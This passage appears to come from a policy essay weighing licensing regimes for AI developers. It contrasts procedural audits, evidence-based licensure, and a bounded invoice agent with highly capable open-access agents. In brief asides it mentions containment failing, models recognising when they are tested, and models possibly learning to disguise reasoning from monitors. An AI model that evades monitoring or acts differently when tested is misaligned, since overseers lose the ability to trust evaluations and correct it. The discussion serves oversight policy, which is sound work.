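A developer licence would rest heavily on audits of procedure, which are weak evidence about any particular model. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an essay by David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned. Robinson argues that the problem is deeper than specific rules or new laws and lies in the companies' culture. The Nimrod's safety case had every required procedure and advisers to check it. Licensing could also protect the largest companies from new competitors, which may be unable to afford the audits.

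Some would refuse both kinds of licence for now. Containment has failed twice at a company that was trying hard to make it work, models recognise when they are being tested, and monitoring depends on reasoning that models may learn to disguise. Nobody has agreed on how much evidence is enough. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* (2026) quotes OpenAI's hope that international standards will one day define "high-quality evidence". A licence granted before such standards exist could give the public unjustified confidence. Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards.

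This last position seems right for the most capable agents with open access to tools and the internet. Evidence-based licensure puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the authority should refuse a licence if the developer cannot yet show that tests predict behaviour. The invoice agent need not wait for the same reason, because most of its argument rests on database permissions, a payment cap and a clerk, all of which an inspector can check without knowing the model's reasoning. An authority could begin by requiring developers to keep unalterable records, report incidents promptly and use evaluators whom the company cannot dismiss. These duties need no pass mark, and the authority could decide later whether the evidence they produce is good enough to support a licence.
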